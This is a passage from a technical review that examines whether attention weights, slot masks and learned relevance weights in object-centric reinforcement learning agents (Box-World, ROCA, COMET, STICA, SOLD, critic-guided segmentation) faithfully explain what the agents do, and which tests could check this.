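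Zambaldi and colleagues base their claim of interpretability on the weights $w_{ij}$, which they drew as arrows from the objects on the correct path of an example level. In one head, each key attended mostly to the locks it could open, and in another, mostly to the agent. Because a key and its lock have the same colour, the first head might only have been matching colours, so they repeated the analysis with an input code that paired keys and locks arbitrarily. Keys still attended to their locks, locks attended to their keys, and all objects attended to the agent. They conclude from this that the model's internal computations were interpretable and matched those expected of a model that computes relations relevant to the task.

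The recoding control rules out the simplest alternative explanation, but Zambaldi and colleagues did not cut or change any link to see whether the agent would choose a different lock. They say the weights reflect the options available once the agent has a key. When two locks fit the same key, arrows to both show the agent's options but not how it chooses between them.

The pictures also show only a selection of the weights. Even a 10 by 10 grid would give 10,000 weights per head, and the researchers looked at the rows for objects they already knew to be important. A cell may also include information about more than one object. After two layers that each combine 2 by 2 neighbouring positions, a cell can draw on a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, so the cell for a lock may also describe the box's contents.

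The agent with attention beat a human grandmaster's score on four of seven small tasks from the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent without attention did so on two and came close on most of the others. The pictures of attention come only from Box-World, where attention helped much more.

### A graph network over ready-made slots

Ugadiarov, Vorobyov and Panov (2023), in *Relational Object-Centric Actor-Critic*, used real slots. Their agent, ROCA, takes its slots from SLATE, which they trained beforehand on images from random play and then froze. It treats the slots as a graph in which every slot has a link to every other. Its transition model predicts how each slot will change after an action $a$:

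$$\Delta z^i=\text{node}\Big(z^i,a,\sum_{j\neq i}\text{edge}(z^i,z^j,a)\Big)$$

There are no attention weights, so the edge network has to make a message small when it doesn't matter. Three more graph networks predict the reward, estimate the value of a state and choose the action. To rate an action, the critic adds the predicted reward to the discounted value of the predicted next state:

$$Q(z,a)=R(z,a)+\gamma\,V(z+\Delta z)$$

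In one task, a simulated robot finger had to touch a violet cube without first touching any of three others. In another, the agent moved coloured shapes around a grid until each hit a target. ROCA learned faster or scored higher than other slot-based agents on most of these tasks. On the hardest task, a 10 by 10 grid with seven shapes to deliver, ROCA delivered five, and no other method achieved a positive return. DreamerV3, a leading agent that represents the scene as a whole, performed about as well as ROCA on the small grids.

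The ablations show that the graph contributed to this. When Ugadiarov and colleagues averaged the slots into one vector, the agent did clearly worse than when graph networks processed them separately. Predicting the next state in the critic improved performance further.

Ugadiarov and colleagues describe learning such a model as discovering the causal relationships in the environment. But they did not examine individual edges, so they make no specific claim about what any edge shows. With ten slots, as in the robot task, each of the four networks has 90 edges, and every edge is a vector.

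One experiment could have made the links readable. The researchers added a network that gave each pair of objects a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the two were interacting, and a penalty that pushed these numbers towards 0.05. A second version gave a weight to each object instead of each pair. The researchers measured only performance, and neither version improved it. For someone inspecting the model, it would have been more useful to check whether the numbers rose when two shapes collided, because a model with readable links would be worth having even if it only matched the original's performance.

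In the finger task, ROCA's success rate fell from 97.5 to 85 per cent when the three wrong cubes had colours it hadn't seen in training. Either SLATE described the new colours badly, or the links learned by the graph networks relied on something tied to the old ones. Intervening on single slots could have shown which.

Agents may not need to compare every pair of objects. *Compositional Multi-Object Reinforcement Learning with Linear Relation Networks* (Mambelli, Träuble and colleagues, 2022) compares each object only with the goal, so ten objects need ten comparisons. A simulated robot trained this way with three cubes kept its skill at pushing or lifting the chosen one when the number of cubes changed, but an agent with attention modelled on Zambaldi and colleagues' design did not. Box-World hadn't exposed this weakness because its grid always has the same number of cells. However, a version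 that compared all pairs without attention also worked with more cubes, so the success didn't come from having fewer links. These agents received the cubes' true positions from the simulator, which avoids the problem of faulty slots.

### Whether attention explains anything

Researchers have debated what attention weights mean mostly in language processing, where the weights apply to words instead of objects. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks that read a text, weight its words and give an answer. They reasoned that weights that explain an answer should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing those weights should change the answer.

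Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and the effect of removing each word was about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Jain and Wallace then searched for weights $\tilde\alpha$ as different as possible from the originals $\alpha$ that left the answer $\hat y$ almost unchanged:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\hat y(\tilde\alpha)-\hat y(\alpha)|\le 0.01$$

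JSD measures how far apart two sets of weights are. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. The locks example shows how this can happen. If both locks sent the message 3, the total would be 3 whatever the weights were.

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) gives the best reply. It points out that a trained part of the model computes the weights, so inserting weights by hand for each text doesn't show that any real model would produce them. The weights are also only one possible explanation. A review of 179 words has 179 weights but only one answer, so many combinations of weights will give the same answer.

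They also proposed better tests. The first replaces the attention weights with equal ones. This hardly affected accuracy on two sets of news articles, so attention couldn't explain much there. But on hospital records for diabetes, it lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.78 to 0.71. The second test gives the original model's weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. On the diabetes records, the simpler model scored 0.75 with those weights, compared with 0.70 with weights it learned itself and 0.40 with equal weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered.

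Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to give the same answers with different weights. They succeeded, though the weights differed less than Jain and Wallace's had. On three of the four datasets, the simpler model performed much worse with these weights than with the original ones. They conclude that whether attention weights explain a model's answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which describes what the model did. They accept that the alternative weights are a reason for caution for anyone seeking a single faithful explanation.

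Both sides studied text models, but Jain and Wallace's diagnosis also applies to objects. They found much better agreement when the network processed each word separately before weighting it. On the film reviews, correlations for one measure were around 0.65, compared with 0.37 for a recurrent network. They attribute the difference to the recurrent network mixing the words first, so that a weight on "waste" applies to a vector that may describe the whole sentence. Brady and colleagues found that slots can also contain information about other objects. The Box-World agent needed several rounds of attention for levels with long dead ends, and after the first round the vector for a key already contains information from other locations.

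Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test also weakens the case for R-NEM's pictures. They came from videos with four balls, where a model without attention weights predicted equally well. The Box-World agent does better on a similar test, since replacing attention altogether lowered its performance by at least 23 percentage points. This shows that attention as a whole mattered, but not that any particular arrow did.

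Attention weights may not help people even when they agree with other measures of importance. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) considered only tasks where the two correlated well, and still concluded from experiments with people that attention was unsuitable as an explanation for increasing trust and reliance. However, more trust isn't always desirable, since a person who trusts a bad agent less may have understood it better.

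### Removing an object or a link

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importance scores should use attention at all, when other methods exist for exactly that purpose. With an agent built on slots, the most direct method is to remove something and compare the agent's action probabilities $\pi$ before and after:

$$\Delta_j=D\big(\pi(\cdot|z),\,\pi(\cdot|z\setminus z_j)\big),\qquad \Delta_{ij}=D\big(\pi(\cdot|z),\,\pi(\cdot|z,\ \alpha_{ij}=0)\big)$$

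The first score measures the effect of removing object $j$ altogether, and the second measures the effect of removing only its message to object $i$. Here $D$ is any measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The two scores can differ. For example, every cell in the Box-World agent also contributes directly to the summary that reaches the policy, so a lock could influence the action even if no key attended to it.

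In their review of this debate, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue that intervention is stronger evidence than visualisation, but warn that two parts doing the same job can each look unimportant when only one is removed. This is a likely problem in Box-World, where keys attend to locks and locks attend to keys, so a test would have to remove both directions at once. Removal can also produce inputs unlike any the network met in training, so some researchers substitute an average value rather than zero.

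### Links that a model has to get right

In a newer approach, the model outputs which objects interact, and researchers compare that output with the true interactions. Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025) took this approach in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* with a system called FIOC-WM. It finds slots in the features of a pretrained vision network, separates each object's fixed properties from its changing ones, and at every moment produces a graph that marks each pair of objects as linked or not. Only linked objects can affect each other's predicted motion.

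Feng and colleagues compared several ways of finding the links. One learns the yes-or-no values while training the model to predict what happens next. Another leaves out object $i$ and checks whether the prediction for object $j$ gets worse:

$$\mathrm{CMI}_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(s^j_{t+1}\,|\,a_t,s_t)}{p(s^j_{t+1}\,|\,a_t,s_t\setminus s^i_t)}\right]$$

If the model gives a ball's actual next state a probability of 0.8 when it knows about a second ball and 0.2 when it doesn't, that moment contributes log 4, or 1.39. If the probability is 0.8 either way, it contributes nothing. A third method reads the links from attention weights. The simulator knows which shapes really interacted, so the researchers could score the errors in each graph, with 0 as a perfect score:

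| Scene | Learned yes-or-no links | Leaving out an object | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 objects | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 9 objects | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 9 objects, new properties | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 8 objects, new combinations | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Attention did worst in every setting except the last row, where leaving out an object did worse. That 0.50 may be a misprint, since the same method scored 0.19 with six objects and 0.39 with ten. These scores are much better evidence than a few frames in which balls light up, and they suggest that attention weights are a poor substitute for links trained to describe interactions. But even the best method made many errors in crowded scenes. When few objects touch, a graph with no links would also be right about most pairs, and Feng and colleagues don't report a score for such a graph.

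The links also helped the agent. On simulated household tasks for a robot arm, replacing the learned graph with one that linked everything reduced the success rate from 81 to 63 per cent. ROCA gained nothing from sparse links, perhaps because it used them only to scale messages, whereas FIOC-WM also uses them to plan. One policy chooses which link to create next, such as arm to kettle and then kettle to stove, and a second policy moves the arm to create it.

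An inspector could read those chosen links as a list of intended steps and check whether the arm carries them out. The links in the predicted graph instead describe what affects what in the world. A correct link between the rock and the agent in the yard would mean that the rock can stop the agent, but it wouldn't show whether the policy takes the rock into account.

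## Agents that learn which fixed slots matter

An encoder can first divide the image into slots by appearance alone, and the agent can then learn from reward which slots to use. In the yard, the wall would keep its slot whether or not it affected the score, and a separate weight would set how much that slot could influence the agent. This gives an inspector a convenient list of slots and their weights, but the list is useful only if the slots correspond to objects. Some agents perform well with slots that don't correspond to objects at all.

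### Whether agents need good slots

In *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of encoder on unlabelled images and gave the output of each to an agent that learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Four of their tasks use flat coloured shapes, which slot models separate easily. In one, the agent must reach a blue square without touching anything else, and in another it must push the square into a corner. The other two are odd-one-out puzzles, where the target is the only object without a duplicate, or the only one with a certain colour or shape.

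Slots help mainly when an agent has to compare objects, as it does in the puzzles. On those, agents with slots from SLATE or Slot Attention did about as well as agents that received the true state of every object from the simulator, while agents that received the image as a grid of patches failed. On the reaching task, an ordinary convolutional network that learned from reward alone also succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. It matched SLATE on the pushing task, where Slot Attention and IODINE failed.

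The results on the puzzles are also a reason to find the slots without reward. An encoder with a separate channel for each object, trained only on reward, solved about half of the puzzles. Yoon and colleagues suspect that it learned too little because rewards were rare.

How useful good slots are depends on the network that reads them. SLATE's agent solved 98 per cent of both kinds of puzzle with a transformer, which compares the slots with one another, but only 24 and 23 per cent with a plain network reading the same slots. A probe would have found the same information in both agents' slots.

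In the fifth task, a simulated robot finger had to touch a blue object before any other. SLATE sometimes split objects between slots and did not capture the finger accurately, yet the agent using it learned faster and ended with a higher success rate than agents using a convolutional network or a variational autoencoder. An agent can therefore perform well even when its masks may be a poor guide to how it works.

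Nazirjonov and colleagues measured the link between slot quality and success directly. Their robot planner receives a picture of the goal instead of a reward. It samples 300 sequences of moves, predicts the slots each would lead to, keeps the 30 best sequences and samples again around them. The best sequence is the one that minimises the average squared distance between the predicted slots and the goal's slots:

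$$J=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\hat z_k-z_k^{\text{goal}}\rVert^2$$

One study trained a predictor on each of several snapshots of a Slot Contrast encoder, taken at different stages of the encoder's training. In PushT, a two-dimensional task where a disc pushes a T-shaped block into position, planning success rose with foreground ARI (correlation 0.96) and then levelled off. The slot vectors in later snapshots were probably also more informative, so the correlation can't show that better segmentation caused the improvement.

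In a second task, with a robot arm and a small cube, the quality scores started high and success levelled off early. The arm is large and easy to outline, so the scores depend mostly on it and barely on the cube that the task is about.

### Success through the robot's own readings

The same study explains how C-JEPA, the planner from *Causal-JEPA* (2026), can succeed with VideoSAUR's poorly separated slots. C-JEPA has two additions that could make up for them. One is an extra input with the robot's proprioception, its readings of its own body, such as the positions of its joints. The other is a training exercise in which the model has to predict some slots without seeing their history, using the remaining inputs. The exercise is meant to teach the model how objects affect one another. ("Causal" in the name refers to predictive dependencies that survive this hiding, and the paper does not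 claim to identify causes.)

Nazirjonov and colleagues tried every combination on PushT. The figures are success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| Encoder | Robot's own readings | No slots hidden | One slot hidden | Two slots hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Contrast | Yes | 85.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| Slot Contrast | No | 84.7 | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| VideoSAUR | Yes | 73.3 | 85.3 | 83.3 |
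| VideoSAUR | No | 74.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |

Hiding slots raised VideoSAUR's success rate from 73.3 to 85.3 per cent when the model had the robot's readings, but lowered it from 74.7 to 52.0 per cent when it didn't. If hiding slots had taught the model about interactions it could see, it should have helped without the readings too. Nazirjonov and colleagues infer that the model used the readings as a shortcut. This is plausible for PushT, because the block moves only when the disc pushes it, so the disc's position helps predict where the block will go. A more direct test would be to feed false readings to the trained planner and see whether its plans fail.

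Someone who watched this planner succeed and then studied its slots would credit the slots with success that was due to the robot's readings. The readings have no mask and don't appear in any picture of the slots, so an inspection has to cover every input to the agent. With Slot Contrast, however, leaving out the readings lowered performance by only 0.6 percentage points. A developer with good slots can therefore leave out the readings with little loss, so that the planner uses only slots.

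That still doesn't guarantee that a person can understand the slots. A planner using VideoSAUR's slots succeeded 74.7 per cent of the time with no readings and no hiding, so a planner can work from a division of the scene that nobody would recognise as objects.

### COMET's relevance weights

The planner's distance $J$ counts every slot equally, so an error in the background's slot matters as much as an error in the block's. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) introduces COMET, an agent that learns to treat slots unequally.

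COMET never changes its slot encoder while learning a task, so reward can't move the edge of a mask or change what a slot contains. For the five tasks from Yoon and colleagues' benchmark, it reuses the SLATE models published with that benchmark. For three other tasks, the researchers trained DINOSAUR or Slot Contrast on 300,000 to 500,000 images from random play, then froze the model. ObjectZero, the earlier agent in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, also used frozen slots.

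COMET chooses each move by searching a tree of possible futures. A transformer predicts how each slot will change after an action and what reward will follow. A policy network proposes actions to try, and a value network rates the resulting situations. COMET explores 50 simulated futures per move and tends to choose the action it tried most often in the search. During training, the policy network learns to match how often the search tried each action.

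The policy and value networks each have their own set of relevance weights. The weight $\alpha_k$ for slot $k$ lies between 0 and 1, and the paper describes it as the probability that the object is relevant. Nobody labels objects as relevant or irrelevant, so each network learns whichever weights help it predict actions or values.

Each network also has a target token, an extra vector that gathers information from the slots and becomes the action or the value. COMET starts from a small matrix that says which kinds of token may influence which. Rows receive influence and columns send it, in the order target, relevant object, irrelevant object:

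$$G=\begin{bmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

The top row lets relevant objects influence the target and shuts irrelevant ones out. Since COMET doesn't know in advance which slots are relevant, a second matrix $W$ gives each slot partial membership of both groups. Suppose the yard has only two slots, with a weight of 0.9 for the apple and 0.2 for the wall. Then

$$W=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0.9&0.1\\0&0.2&0.8\end{bmatrix},\qquad WGW^\top=\begin{bmatrix}1&0.9&0.2\\0&0.82&0.26\\0&0.26&0.68\end{bmatrix}$$

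The rows and columns of the product stand for the target, the apple and the wall. The top row contains the relevance weights. The influence allowed between the apple and wall slots is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, which is the probability that both belong to the same group if their memberships are independent. COMET's policy and value networks have only one attention layer each, and the decision comes from the target token alone, so only the top row affects what COMET does.

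COMET multiplies its ordinary attention by this matrix and rescales each row to sum to 1. Say the target's ordinary attention is 0.2 on itself, 0.3 on the apple and 0.5 on the wall. Multiplying by the top row gives 0.2, 0.27 and 0.1, and rescaling gives 0.35, 0.47 and 0.18. The wall goes from having the most attention to having the least.

A low weight doesn't guarantee this, though. If the ordinary attention is 0.02 on the target, 0.03 on the apple and 0.95 on the wall, the same weights leave the wall with 80 per cent. Someone who saw only the weights of 0.9 and 0.2 would pick the wrong object. The weights also matter mainly relative to each other, so halving both would leave the balance between apple and wall unchanged. Only a weight of exactly zero blocks a slot's vector regardless of the attention.

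### What COMET's weights looked like

Vakhitov and colleagues tested COMET on eight tasks against other slot-based agents and UniZero, an agent with a similar search that represents the image as a whole. They divided each agent's score on a task by the best score any agent reached on that task. COMET had the highest average early in training. It learned faster and finished higher on the two odd-one-out puzzles, and did about as well as the others at pushing a shape to a goal and at shooting monsters in a video game. It did only moderately well at lifting a block and pushing a cube with a robot arm, where a rival called OCDreamer did better. These comparisons are between whole agents, so they don't show how much the relevance weights contributed.

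The researchers also printed the weights above the slots for sample episodes of every task. In the lifting and cube-pushing tasks, the highest weights mostly went to the robot and the object it had to move. In the monster game, every monster had a high weight, but so did a piece of background. The researchers judged that the value network gave a background slot too much weight near the end of an episode of the shape-pushing task.

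The oddest result comes from the puzzle where one object has a unique colour or shape. COMET did particularly well on it, and the policy network usually gave the target the highest weight. But according to Vakhitov and colleagues, the value network weighted the agent and the target wrongly relative to the other objects. Either the value network relied on the wrong objects without hurting performance, or it got the right information from the wrong slots.

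Before COMET applies its weights, a two-layer transformer lets each slot's vector draw on all the other slots, including those from earlier frames. The vector at the wall's position may well describe the apple too. Setting its weight to zero would block that vector but would not remove any information about the wall in the other vectors. Testing whether COMET depends on the wall would require deleting the wall's slot before this mixing and running the agent again.

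Vakhitov and colleagues call the weights "causality scores", following the earlier agent from which they took the mechanism, but they warn that these are learned relevance weights and not "independently identified causal effects". COMET learns the weights from what helps prediction, without removing an object to see what happens, so a shadow that always falls beside an apple could get as high a weight as the apple.

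### STICA, where the mechanism began

Nishimoto and Matsubara introduced the mechanism in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, as part of an agent called STICA. They say that "causality" here means dependency between tokens, not causality in the causal-inference sense. STICA's policy and value networks learn from sequences that a world model generates, and the agent doesn't use tree search.

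STICA trains its slot autoencoder alongside the rest of the agent instead of freezing it. The autoencoder has one extra vector for whatever stays the same in every frame, such as the layout of the arena and the agent's own body. Its loss has no reward term, so reward doesn't shape the slots directly. Reward could have a slight indirect effect, because one term in the loss pulls the slots towards the world model's predictions, and the world model also learns to predict reward.

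STICA also assigns its weights earlier than COMET does, to the slots themselves before the policy or value network mixes them, so each weight is easier to attribute to one object. But a weight based on one slot can't take the rest of the scene into account. The rock's slot, for example, doesn't normally contain the apple's position, so its weight can't depend on whether the rock blocks the way to the apple. COMET's mixing lets a weight depend on other objects, which the odd-one-out puzzles require.

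Nishimoto and Matsubara tested STICA mainly on Safety Gym, where a simulated robot with a first-person view has to reach target areas or press the right buttons among obstacles. STICA's average return over eight tasks was 12.4, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3. On the simplest task, however, STICA's return was 13.6 and DreamerV3's was 19.1, which suggests that slots brought no benefit there.

Unlike the COMET comparisons, this study isolated the mechanism. Removing the relevance weights substantially lowered performance on two of the button tasks. Switching to an object-based world model without changing the policy and value networks brought only a marginal gain over an agent with no slots. So the agent benefited more from networks that could select among objects than from the objects themselves.

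The weights also narrowed the networks' attention. With the weights, the value network attended almost exclusively to the target button or area, and the policy network attended to the target and a little to other objects, whereas both networks spread their attention over many objects when the weights were removed. When the researchers instead removed the separate background vector, both networks also attended heavily to the background. Nishimoto and Matsubara call the resulting pictures of attention human-interpretable. The pictures are easy to read, but because they show attention, they are open to the same doubts as the links between objects in relational encoders.

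Safety Gym normally records dangerous contact with obstacles as a cost, separate from the reward, but Nishimoto and Matsubara used only the reward. An obstacle then matters only if it delays the robot. A low weight on an obstacle could therefore be accurate and still be the most important thing for a safety inspector to notice, because it would mean that training gave the agent no reason to avoid collisions.

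### SOLD and the goal that disappeared

An agent can also select slots using ordinary attention, without any relevance weights. In *SOLD*, Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues (2024) built a robot agent whose actor, critic and reward predictor each use a transformer to process the slots from the current and all earlier frames. In each network, an output token gathers relevant information from these slots through attention.

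SOLD's advantage over DreamerV3 was largest when the robot had to compare objects. When the target was the object with a unique colour, SOLD succeeded in 74.6 per cent of episodes on average over four tasks, against 33.1 per cent for DreamerV3 and 6.9 per cent for a version with one vector for the whole image. When the target's colour was always the same, the averages were much closer, at 89.4 per cent for SOLD and 81.7 per cent for DreamerV3. This agrees with what Yoon and colleagues found for a simpler agent.

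Mosbach and colleagues claim that SOLD's attention is interpretable, and illustrate this with an episode in which the arm pushes a green cube to a place marked by a red sphere. The actor attended mainly to the robot and the green cube, and ignored the other blocks. The sphere had been hidden for 15 steps by the moment shown, yet the actor still attended to its slot from the last frame where it was visible. The transformer lowers its attention scores for older slots, so this one must have matched strongly enough to overcome that penalty.

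This example is a good illustration because it suggests that the agent remembers where the goal is, which a person couldn't guess from the current image. If so, deleting the sphere's old slot, or replacing it with one from a different position, should make the arm push the cube to the wrong place. Mosbach and colleagues did not test this, so the claim rests on how the attention looks. The sphere's newer slots might still contain its position, because the encoder updates each slot from its previous version.

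Reward gradients do not reach SOLD's slot encoder. Mosbach and colleagues specify that the reward loss updates only the reward predictor, and that the actor's and critic's losses update only those two networks. The encoder, a video version of Slot Attention called SAVi, first learns from about a million frames of random play, then keeps learning on the frames the agent collects.

Reward can therefore affect the slots by changing what the agent sees. A robot acting at random rarely lifts a block, so the encoder gets almost no training frames of blocks in the air. Once the robot has learned from reward to lift blocks, the encoder can learn from frames of lifted blocks. When Mosbach and colleagues froze the encoder for comparison, a green block faded from the reconstruction as the gripper raised it. In another episode, the frozen encoder merged a blue block with the blue parts of the arm, and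 the reconstruction showed a nonexistent piece of arm between the gripper's fingers. Reconstructions from the encoder that kept learning showed both scenes correctly.

COMET's encoders are frozen after training mostly on random play, so they run the same risk.

### Choosing slots by what predicts the action

Slots can also be selected without reward. In *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning*, Klepach, Nikulin and colleagues wanted an agent to imitate experts from videos that mostly lack a record of the experts' actions. The videos have moving backgrounds, which can cause errors when a model infers actions from changes in the picture. The researchers used VideoSAUR to divide the videos into slots and then had to choose which slots to keep.

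They chose which slots to keep by using a probe on a small number of videos with recorded actions. For each slot, they compressed the vector to its main directions of variation, fitted a linear model to predict the expert's action, and measured the error on held-out videos. They kept the slot or slots with the lowest error. The same selection works for the whole dataset because the fixed starting vectors keep each slot's contents similar from video to video.

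A single slot predicted the actions far better than the rest when there were up to eight slots, and two slots did so together when there were more. Klepach and colleagues also trained imitators on individual slots in a basketball task, and only those trained on the slots the probe had ranked highest had any success. This is stronger evidence than an attention map because it shows that the chosen slots were enough for an agent to act on. Selecting slots also recovered about half of the performance lost to the moving backgrounds.

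A slot can predict actions even if the expert wasn't responding to it. The probe can pick the robot's own arm because the arm's position reveals what it is about to do. The probe can also miss an essential object, such as a basketball hoop that is always in the same place. The hoop's slot predicts nothing, even though the expert's every move depends on where the hoop is.

The selected slots also combined several objects. In the robot videos, Klepach and colleagues expected separate slots for the arm, the hammer and the ball, but VideoSAUR put such task-relevant objects together in one slot, even when it had more slots than there were objects. With 15 slots, only seven were distinct and the others were near-copies. The researchers think this happened because the arm and the target hardly changed from one video to the next, so nothing in training pushed the model to separate objects that moved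 together. In those videos, finding that a slot predicts the action therefore doesn't show which object in the slot predicts it.

### When the slot itself is wrong

A relevance weight can't fix that problem because it applies to a slot as a whole. Suppose one slot contains both the apple and part of the wall, and treat its vector as a simple sum of the two. Then

$$\alpha\,(s_{\text{apple}}+s_{\text{wall}})=\alpha\,s_{\text{apple}}+\alpha\,s_{\text{wall}}$$

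No value of $\alpha$ keeps the apple and drops the wall. The agent may still ignore the wall, since the layers that take the slot as input can learn to use only the directions that describe the apple. But the inspector can't see that selection inside the network, only a weight of 0.9 on a mask that covers both. Blanking the slot would remove the apple and the wall together.

Vakhitov and colleagues report that COMET's encoders sometimes put the cube and the background in one slot on the robot tasks, and they think this is why COMET did only moderately well there. A high weight on that slot can't show whether the policy used the cube or the background. Merging is less of a problem in Nazirjonov and colleagues' cube task, where the robot arm shared a slot with its shadow, because few people would need to tell those apart unless the lighting changed.

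Splitting an object across several slots does much less harm than missing it, because an object that the encoder misses gets no weight. In COMET's finger task, the robot's parts occupied several slots, and all of them received high weights in the policy network. An inspector can add the masks of those slots together and conclude that the robot matters.

As with R-NEM's links, a weight of zero is the most informative, provided that the slot covers one whole object and the network hasn't already mixed it with other slots. Anyone relying on the weights has to check the masks first. Frozen slots make this practical because the encoder doesn't change while the agent learns, but they also prevent reward from correcting any faults found. In SOLD, continued training on new frames separated the blue block from the arm without using reward, but such training might never separate a hammer from an arm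 that always moves with it.

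## Masks and slots shaped by reward

A relevance weight can't separate an apple from a wall that shares its slot. Reward can correct this only if it affects the masks or the contents of the slots. Greff and colleagues proposed this kind of influence when they suggested letting the task steer IODINE. Some researchers have used reward to train a network that outlines whatever leads to reward. Others have used it to choose what each slot should help the agent predict, or to decide which fragments of a scene belong together. Several also call the results explainable or interpretable.

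### Outlining what the critic values

*Critic Guided Segmentation of Rewarding Objects in First-Person Views* (Melnik, Harter and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that learned to outline tree trunks from recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft. The players chop trees and earn a point when they collect a log. Fewer than 1 per cent of the images come with a reward, and the training data contain no outlines.

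A critic first learns to predict discounted future reward from a single 64-by-64-pixel image. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.98, so an image ten steps before a log has a value of about 0.82. The researchers then collect images with predicted values above 0.7 (high-value) and below 0.3 (low-value). If the critic is right, the next log is at most 17 steps away in the high-value images and at least 60 steps away in the low-value ones.

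A second network looks at a high-value image $A$ and outputs a mask $M$, which gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. The mask swaps pixels between $A$ and a low-value image $B$:

$$X=(1-M)\,A+M\,B,\qquad Y=M\,A+(1-M)\,B$$

So $X$ is the high-value image with its masked part replaced, and $Y$ is the low-value image with that part pasted in. If the mask covers everything that made $A$ valuable, the critic's values should swap as well. Three losses push the mask towards this:

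$$L_{\text{replace}}=(V_B-V_X)^2,\qquad L_{\text{inject}}=(V_A-V_Y)^2,\qquad L_{\text{size}}=|M|$$

Suppose the critic gives $A$ a value of 0.9 and $B$ a value of 0.1. With invented values for the merged images, the losses might be:

| What the mask covers | $V_X$ | $V_Y$ | Replace loss | Inject loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only trunk | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A patch of sky | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
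| One of two trunks | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| The whole image | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Without the size penalty, the whole image would be the perfect mask. The inject loss guards against masks that lower the value of $A$ by pasting in something that confuses the critic, because such masks wouldn't raise the value of $B$.

A network that saw only high-value images would learn to outline something in every image. Melnik and colleagues therefore use a low-value image as $A$ half of the time. Swapping pixels then barely changes the critic's prediction, so the size penalty shrinks the mask towards nothing.

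The mask is more firmly connected to the critic than an attention map is, because training tests how the critic's prediction changes when the masked pixels change. The test is imperfect, since a trunk pasted into an unrelated scene may look unlike anything in the recordings the critic was trained on.

### How well the outlines matched the trunks

To test the masks, Melnik and colleagues modified the game so that it exported the true outlines of the trunks, and collected 18,000 images from ten episodes. They measured the overlap as intersection over union, averaged over ten training runs:

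| Method | Overlap with true trunks |
|---|---|
| Mask covering the whole image | 0.12 |
| Saliency map | 0.22 |
| Their method without the inject loss | 0.35 |
| Their full method | 0.41 |
| Their full method with post-processing | 0.45 |

The saliency map marks the pixels where a small change would most affect the critic's prediction. Post-processing, a standard way of cleaning up noisy masks, improved the learned masks but cut the saliency map's score to 0.11.

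If a mask has the same area as the trunks, an overlap of 0.41 means that about 58 per cent of it lies on them. A person could probably tell that the network had found trunks, but couldn't rely on the mask's edges. The scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers used labelled evaluation images to choose the thresholds of 0.7 and 0.3 and the post-processing settings.

The researchers' choice of training images also affected what the masks covered. After chopping the base of a tree, players usually stand under its floating crown and chop the rest from below. Melnik and colleagues deleted the 35 images after each reward, which removed most of these scenes, to keep the signal on approaching and chopping trunks. If they had kept those images, the critic would also have learned to assign high value to views of the crown from below, and the masks might have included leaves.

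Trees are also almost always in the middle of the image when a reward arrives, so the critic could have learned to value whatever was in the middle. To counter this, the researchers shifted the images sideways at random by up to 12 pixels. Both steps are sensible, but they depended on people already knowing that trunks were the right objects to find, and in an unfamiliar task nobody would know which scenes to delete.

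Melnik and colleagues write that such a network can support an agent in a way that is "intuitive and explainable to a human". Their method was part of the winning entry in a 2020 Minecraft competition, but they did not test whether the masks helped anyone understand or predict the agent. The mask explains the critic, and the policy may attend to different objects, as *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* found for the agent STICA.

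### Moving a robot's focus

Lee, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze on the Prize*, use reward to place one soft ellipse over the features of a robot's camera image. Five numbers set the ellipse's position and shape, and features outside it become fainter. To train it, the researchers look for images that have similar features but led to different returns, on the reasoning that whatever distinguishes them probably matters for the task. For an image $a$, they pick a similar image with a higher return ($+$) and one with a lower return ($-$), and minimise

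$$L=\max\big(0,\;D(z_a,z_+)-D(z_a,z_-)+\alpha\big)$$

Here $z$ is the image's features after the ellipse has faded everything outside it, $D$ is the distance between two sets of features, and $\alpha$ is a margin. Suppose the margin is 0.2. If the ellipse lies on an empty part of the table, both distances might be 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.2. If moving the ellipse onto a block leaves the first distance at 0.1 and raises the second to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.

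On one simulated task, poking a cube, the robot with the ellipse reached a 50 per cent success rate in 2.52 times fewer steps than a robot without it. On a cluttered block-pushing task, an ellipse trained only on the ordinary reinforcement learning loss did worse than no ellipse, and adding the comparison of returns to the training fixed this.

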